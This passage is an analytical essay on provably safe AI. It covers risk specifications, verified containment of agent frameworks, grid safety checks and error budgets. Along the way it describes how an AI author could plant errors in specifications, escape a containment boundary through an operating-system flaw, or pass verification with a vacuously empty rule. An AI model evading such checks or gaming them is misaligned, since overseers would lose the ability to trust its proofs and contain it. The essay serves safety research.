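Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which they say should ideally come from collective deliberation. One form they mention is a limit on how often accidents of a given size may happen each year. A town might accept a wet road once in ten years but a burst tank only once in a thousand. No expert can derive either number from physics, and the definition leaves open who should take part in the deliberation and how they should settle disagreements.

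The water company would be the obvious body to approve the tank's specification, but it has little reason to notice the omission, because it pays if the tank overflows and may pay nothing if the road floods. The people who use the road do have a reason, and they may know about the channel when the company's engineers don't. Including them is fair and also improves the specification. This is easy when the people affected live on one street, but there is no agreed way to do it for a general-purpose AI that people use all over the world.

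The people with the best claim to decide often cannot read the formula. The road's users can say whether they would tolerate a wet road, but few of them know temporal logic. Training in the logic gives experts no special right to decide how often the road may flood. It would be sensible for the users to write the statement of intent and judge the examples, and for the experts to certify that the formula agrees with those judgements. Mistakes could still arise in translating between the two groups, especially if the AI does the translating.

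Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with the way the United States approves medicines. A drug company has to satisfy government-appointed experts, under standards that society has agreed. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar standards for AI, with computer hardware that runs only programs with a proof of compliance. The comparison supports giving the final say to a public body rather than the developer. But drug regulators look at the evidence for each drug and can use their judgement when something unexpected turns up, whereas a proof checker applies the approved text exactly as written, including any mistakes.

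Someone therefore has to be able to change the text. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", rules that limit how other rules may change, for example by fixing a voting procedure. The voting rule needs as much care as the specification. If a small committee can amend the text overnight, an AI that wants a weaker specification can wait until the text is frozen and then try to persuade the committee to amend it. If amendments need a national vote, the road may keep flooding for a year because of a known mistake. A reasonable compromise might let a few people immediately tighten the specification or shut the system down, but require the full procedure to loosen the specification. Even tightening can do harm, since a stricter limit on the drain makes the tank more likely to overflow.

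Votes can also produce a specification that no controller can satisfy. If every group can add a clause and nobody can remove one, the road's users might forbid more than 2 units a minute while the company forbids a level of 92. No controller can meet both clauses in a storm of 4 units. Ranking the clauses avoids this, but then some people lose, and they may reasonably ask why they should accept the result.

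### Narrow and broad definitions of harm

Even people who agree may be unable to state formally what they mean. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone has been harmed. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens to them, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

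A specification can deal with a vague word by forbidding the disputed cases along with the clear ones. This works when many useful actions are clearly safe. For example, the tank's drain can run at 2 units a minute all year without anyone claiming harm. But hardly any advice about medicine, money or marriage is clearly safe, because someone could be worse off after following almost any of it. A chatbot that avoided every disputed case would have to refuse most of the questions people ask.

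Another approach is to learn people's standards from their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data can't identify a single set of preferences, however much data there is. Suppose the tank's operators opened the drain at 90 every time for twenty years, and the road never flooded because the rain was light. Their records would look the same whether or not they would have minded a flooded road. Only a heavier storm or a direct question could show whether they would.

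Developers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for the whole self-driving car, for instance by requiring it not to hit anything. The proof then has to allow for the camera's mistakes. This approach helps much more with physical harms such as collisions and floods, which can be measured, than with deception, humiliation or the loss of a livelihood, which have no obvious physical measure.

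Supporters reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do, if only as a target for training. They expect better AI to make specifications easier to write, because it can propose drafts, criticise them and find cases where they differ. That seems right for drafting, but better AI doesn't make people better at judging what they are shown, and it may well be more persuasive.

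A specification can be very short if a neural network decides which situations count as harm. Any reviewer can read "The probability of harm stays below one in a million", but reviewers can't read the definition of harm, because it consists of the network's millions of internal numbers. They can test the network on examples, as they would test any other AI. But approving the specification still means trusting what an AI has learned to call harm, and human approval was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

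## Judging a whole case from start to finish

Developers usually submit a proof, a world model and a specification together when they ask reviewers for permission to switch a system on. How much the reviewers must take on trust depends heavily on whether the system is software, a physical plant or an adviser that talks to people.

### A software boundary around an AI agent

AI agents act through an ordinary program, usually called an agent framework, that opens files and runs tools when the model requests it. The framework is far easier to reason about than the AI model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a safety theorem for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines.

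Their method makes no assumption about the AI. In the verification language Dafny, they declare it as a procedure with no contents, so the proof has to hold for every request the interface permits, in any order. They prove that the framework reads files only inside one chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a fixed number of steps. The proof is by induction, like the one for the tank. They describe an abstract machine and prove that it never breaks these rules. Then they prove that the framework and the machine start in matching states, and that each step of the framework matches a step of the machine. Dafny compiles the verified code into the program that runs.

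This puts the agent outside the trusted base, since the theorem holds whether or not the agent is aligned. The trusted base still contains the rules, the matching between abstract and real events, some connecting code, and Dafny with its compiler. Dafny normally relies on z3, the solver whose bugs led Philipp to build separate checkers.

The trusted base also includes the assumption that the agent can affect the world only through the framework. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the core of Linux, unnoticed for nearly a decade, that could give an ordinary program full control of a machine. An agent that exploited such a flaw would bypass the framework even though the theorem would still be true. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox as well. They also warn that if the interface includes a command that can run any program, the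 guarantee is only as good as the limits on that command.

The agent is outside the trusted base, but whether to trust the proof's author is a separate question. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specification, the model of the framework and the proof. One useful precaution was to hide the framework's code from the AI while it derived the safety rules, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. Automatic tests then confirmed that a gutted proof and a proof with a planted error both failed.

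These tests missed a serious gap. In one trial, the agent was supposed to fetch only approved documents. The template for the rules had a list for tool calls but none for documents. When Moon and Varshney let the AI see the code, to measure the effect of hiding it, the AI left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and nothing restricted which documents the agent fetched. Dafny accepted the proof and every test passed. When the code was hidden, the AI recorded each fetched document as a tool call, so the rule restricted the documents as intended.

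Nothing suggests that the AI meant to deceive anyone, but a dishonest author could do the same deliberately. Moon and Varshney propose also testing whether each rule applies to at least one event that can actually occur. Reviewers can do a similar check by hand by asking for an example of a request that each rule blocks.

The evidence comes from two small programs and an interface with four kinds of action, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on commercial frameworks, which have dozens of kinds. Still, this is the most complete of the three cases. An AI wrote nearly everything, and the parts that must still be taken on trust are mostly short enough to read.

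### A controller for a power grid

A software boundary could guarantee that an AI never orders the tank's drain to release more than 2 units a minute, but it couldn't show that 2 units is safe, because that depends on the roadside channel. A proof about a power grid likewise needs a model of the grid.

Nobody appears to have published a complete case for a working grid, with an AI-written world model, an AI-written specification and a machine-checked proof. The nearest attempts cover parts of the problem, mostly in simulation. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with AI. The project lists ARIA's proof-checking workflow as an objective, but its main results so far are a coordination method and a study of data centres that help steady the grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power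 Grid Operation* (2026) places a fixed safety program between a learned controller and a simulated grid, and leaves trials with human operators for later work.

In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a safety program contains a bad AI. The AI drafts several steps of a plan, and a trusted program simulates them and stops at the first step that breaks a limit. A second program estimates whether the safe steps would cost too much. The system carries out the part of the plan that passes both checks. If nothing passes, a trusted solver chooses the next action.

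A language model with 12 billion parameters broke a simulated battery's limits in 98% of runs when it acted directly, but in none when the checks were in place. An attacking program given the exact details of the checks also failed to break the limits, and only forced the system to call the slow solver at every step. On the larger problem of choosing which power plants to run, using a small language model's drafts roughly halved the total computing time but raised costs by 2.1%.

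The result is strong for the part tested, but the world model was guaranteed to be correct because the checking program knew the simulated battery's exact rules. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the model's predictions, the program still let no violation through, but random noise is much easier to handle than a model that is consistently wrong in one direction. They also assume that the solver always has a safe action available, whereas the tank has none in a storm of 4 units a minute.

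In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested what happens when the information about a power grid is false. An operator had to decide whether 26 solar installations in a simulated network could export more power without pushing the voltage above 1.05 times its normal value. The checking program used the same data as whoever made the request.

Suppose the true voltage is 1.04, and an attacker falsifies the solar readings so that the estimate is 1.02. The request would add 0.015, so the program calculates 1.035 and approves it, but the real voltage rises to 1.055. Standard tests for bad data rarely detect this, because such networks have few sensors and therefore few other readings to check the solar readings against.

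Under this attack, the program approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia then took four readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker couldn't alter, and added the predicted rise to each. In the example, that gives 1.04 + 0.015 = 1.055, and the program refuses. Approvals of unsafe requests fell to 3.1%, though the program also refused 22% of the safe ones. All the requests were deliberately close to the limit, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use.

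How the program used the readings mattered as much as having them. Xia fed the same four readings into the overall estimate of the grid and compared it with the direct check. When both were set to refuse the same number of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check let through 8%. Attacks designed against the direct check still got 20% of unsafe requests through after Xia had fixed one weakness in it.

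The attacker Xia describes corrupted data and wasn't an AI author, but Xia points out that the evidence looks the same whether somebody falsified a record or mistyped it. A slanted world model would mislead the checking program in the same way. Reviewers of a grid case should therefore ask which measurements the author could not have influenced, and whether the check uses them directly.

### An AI that advises people

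Nobody appears to have produced a safety proof for an AI that gives people open-ended advice, and it is hard to say what theorem such a proof would establish. The software boundary doesn't help, because the AI is permitted to message an engineer, who can then bypass the framework by opening a valve by hand.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, attribute the difficulty to language models' lack of an explicit world model. A driving instructor needs to know the rules of the road and what the learner believes about them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a language model has no explicit model of either, so only limited assurance is possible, and it has to come from outside programs that have such models. Their conclusion that language models are "completely unpredictable" is too strong for today's systems. But even if a current model understands learner drivers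 very well, reviewers can't read that understanding or check a proof against it.

Two weaker kinds of assurance exist, one of which is statistical. Moon and Varshney describe methods that put rigorous limits on how often a language model leaks personal information, or behaves badly over a long conversation, given a particular distribution of prompts. Such a limit depends on the prompts, just as the tank theorem depends on the inflow, and people in distress or trying to cause trouble may write very different prompts.

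The other covers advice in the form of a plan. Ammann's 2026 plan includes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that a program can check against a model. If an AI recommends a week of drain settings, a program can confirm that they keep the modelled tank below 92. It can't confirm that the AI's explanation of the settings is fair, or that the engineer will use them.

| Case | Part | Who wrote it | What checks it | What people still take on trust |
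|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software boundary | World model | AI, from the framework's code | Dafny, and tests of the compiled program | That the agent has no way round the framework |
| | Specification | AI, from a template | Automatic tests, which missed an empty rule | That the rules forbid what people want forbidden |
| | Proof | AI | Dafny | Nothing beyond Dafny |
| | Proof checker | Dafny's developers | Its wider use | Dafny, its solver and its compiler |
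| Power grid, in simulation | World model | Researchers, from the operator's records | Independent meter readings | The meters, and the predicted effect of each action |
| | Specification | Engineers, from limits on voltage and equipment | Human review | That these limits cover the harms that matter |
| | Proof | Nobody, for an AI-written case; a program tests each action instead | Deliberate attacks | That a safe fallback action always exists |
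| | Proof checker | Researchers, who wrote the testing program | Deliberate attacks and added noise | The testing program |
| Advice to people | World model | Nobody | Nothing | How people will act on the advice |
| | Specification | Nobody, except for narrow rules such as "no personal data" | Human review | What counts as harmful advice |
| | Proof | Nobody; some statistical limits exist | Sampled conversations | That real conversations resemble the sample |
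| | Proof checker | Nobody, except for plans with a formal model | That model | Everything the AI says besides the plan |

### Putting numbers in the error budget

The error budget adds up the four ways in which harm can occur despite an accepted proof. Suppose the reviewers of a grid controller settle on these invented figures:

- The theorem permits a violation with probability 0.000001 (*v*).
- The proof checker accepted a faulty proof with probability 0.0001 (*f*).
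- The world model is unsound with probability 0.05 (*m*).
- The specification omits a harm that happens with probability 0.02 (*s*).

The sum is 0.070101, so the probability of harm is at most about 7%. That limit is about 70,000 times the violation rate of one in a million that the developers may advertise.

| Improvement | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0101% |
| A proof 1,000 times tighter | 7.0100% |
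| A perfect proof checker | 7.0001% |
| Half as many omissions in the specification | 6.0101% |
| A specification with no omissions | 5.0101% |
| Half the chance of an unsound world model | 4.5101% |

The tighter proof makes no noticeable difference. Better checks on the world model help most, and halving *m* does more than perfecting the specification. Independent measurements can reduce *m*, and so can a monitor with a fallback. If the fallback fails one time in ten, *m* drops to 0.005 and the total to about 2.5%. The specification then accounts for four-fifths of that total, so the next effort should go into the human review.

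Reviewers will disagree about *m* and *s*, so they should try a range of values. If *m* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, the total runs from about 3% to 22%, and the proof adds almost nothing to it at either end. For the advice case, nobody has a basis for estimating either figure. Unknown figures can't be treated as zero, so the only justified upper limit is 100% until somebody can estimate them.

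### Does a trustworthy author make the proof needless?

Critics can put the circularity objection as a dilemma in which the proof adds nothing whether or not the AI can be trusted. If the AI is honest and competent enough to write a correct world model and a good definition of harm, they say, developers could let it run the grid and skip the proof. If it isn't, the proof rests on a model and a definition that nobody should trust.

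This treats trust as all or nothing, but developers usually trust the author only partly. Let *p* be the probability that the author is dishonest. The budget above still applies to an honest author. Suppose that a dishonest one plants an error in the specification and that the reviewers miss it 40% of the time, so *s* becomes 0.4. The probability of harm is then at most 0.0701 + 0.38*p*. For comparison, suppose that an honest AI running the grid directly, with no proof or review, would cause harm with probability 0.15, and that a dishonest one certainly would. The probability of harm would then be 0.15 + 0.85*p*.

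| Probability that the AI is dishonest | Harm if it runs the grid directly | Limit on harm with proof and review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 7% |
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 58% | 26% |

On these figures, the proof and review help at every level of trust, but the gain against a dishonest author comes entirely from the reviewers. If they never caught a planted error, the proof would protect people only from honest mistakes, and the critics would be right about the second half of their dilemma.

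How far people can trust an AI also depends on the task. They have months to examine a model of the grid that it writes, but only seconds to examine its decisions when it runs the grid. An AI might write an honest model only because it expects somebody to check it. That would be a poor reason to put it in charge of the grid, but the model would still be sound, except possibly in the parts people don't check.

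A better reply is that a proof has uses even when its author is perfectly trustworthy. A power company may have excellent reasons to trust its AI that it can't show to the regulator, let alone to a foreign government, but both can run the proof checker for themselves. Ammann adds that the parties need good reason to believe the proof is about the system actually in use, and that some will want cryptographic methods that let them confirm a proof without seeing confidential details.

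This refutes the claim that a proof is unnecessary when its author is trustworthy. The parties still have to agree on a world model and a specification. If each party supplied its own model, a rival could block the controller just as an overcautious builder can.

A proof can also apply to later systems. The theorem about PocketFlow covers every request that any AI could make through the interface, so it remains true when a company replaces its model. People have to trust the author only for the documents they keep. If they relied on the agent's good character instead, they would have to establish it again for every new model.

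Moon and Varshney also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because it depends on how well ordinary code matches its specification. They are right that a stronger agent doesn't create new gaps, but it is more likely to find existing ones. People overlooked the Linux flaw for years, and a future model might find the next one in an afternoon. Developers should therefore raise their estimate of *m* whenever they put a stronger model behind the same boundary, even though the proof hasn't changed.

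### Closed domains and open ones

The three cases support Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that supporters use closed systems to show feasibility and open ones to show urgency, although he allows that the two arguments often come from different people. The best of the cases covers an interface with four kinds of action, and nobody has a case that covers advice. Yet the AI systems Ammann has in mind include some that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology.

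One critic of her essay asked how anybody would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the answer is to use such AI only for tasks with formal specifications, the critic asked what share of economically valuable work that would cover. Nobody seems to have a good estimate, which matters because companies have little reason to accept the restriction if the share is small.

Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the same method can produce many of them. This argument holds for accidents. If 100 systems are equally risky and proofs remove 90% of the risk from 60 of them, the expected number of accidents falls by 54%. But an attacker who can choose a target will pick one of the other 40 systems.

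Narrow guarantees may also fail to combine. Suppose two tanks drain into the same roadside channel, which carries 2 units a minute. Each has a correct proof that it releases no more than 2 units a minute. In a heavy storm they release 4 between them, and the road floods. Somebody has to notice that the tanks share a channel and build a model that contains both. Connecting parts in this way is already hard within a single world model, and the work grows with the number of verified systems.

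Some supporters accept these limits and present the approach as one layer of protection among several. One of them conceded that the word "guaranteed" is then misleading. Narrow proofs can still reduce the harm an open-ended AI does. A chatbot might talk an engineer into ordering a drain rate of 3 units a minute, and a verified controller would block the order. This works only if the engineer can't switch the controller off.
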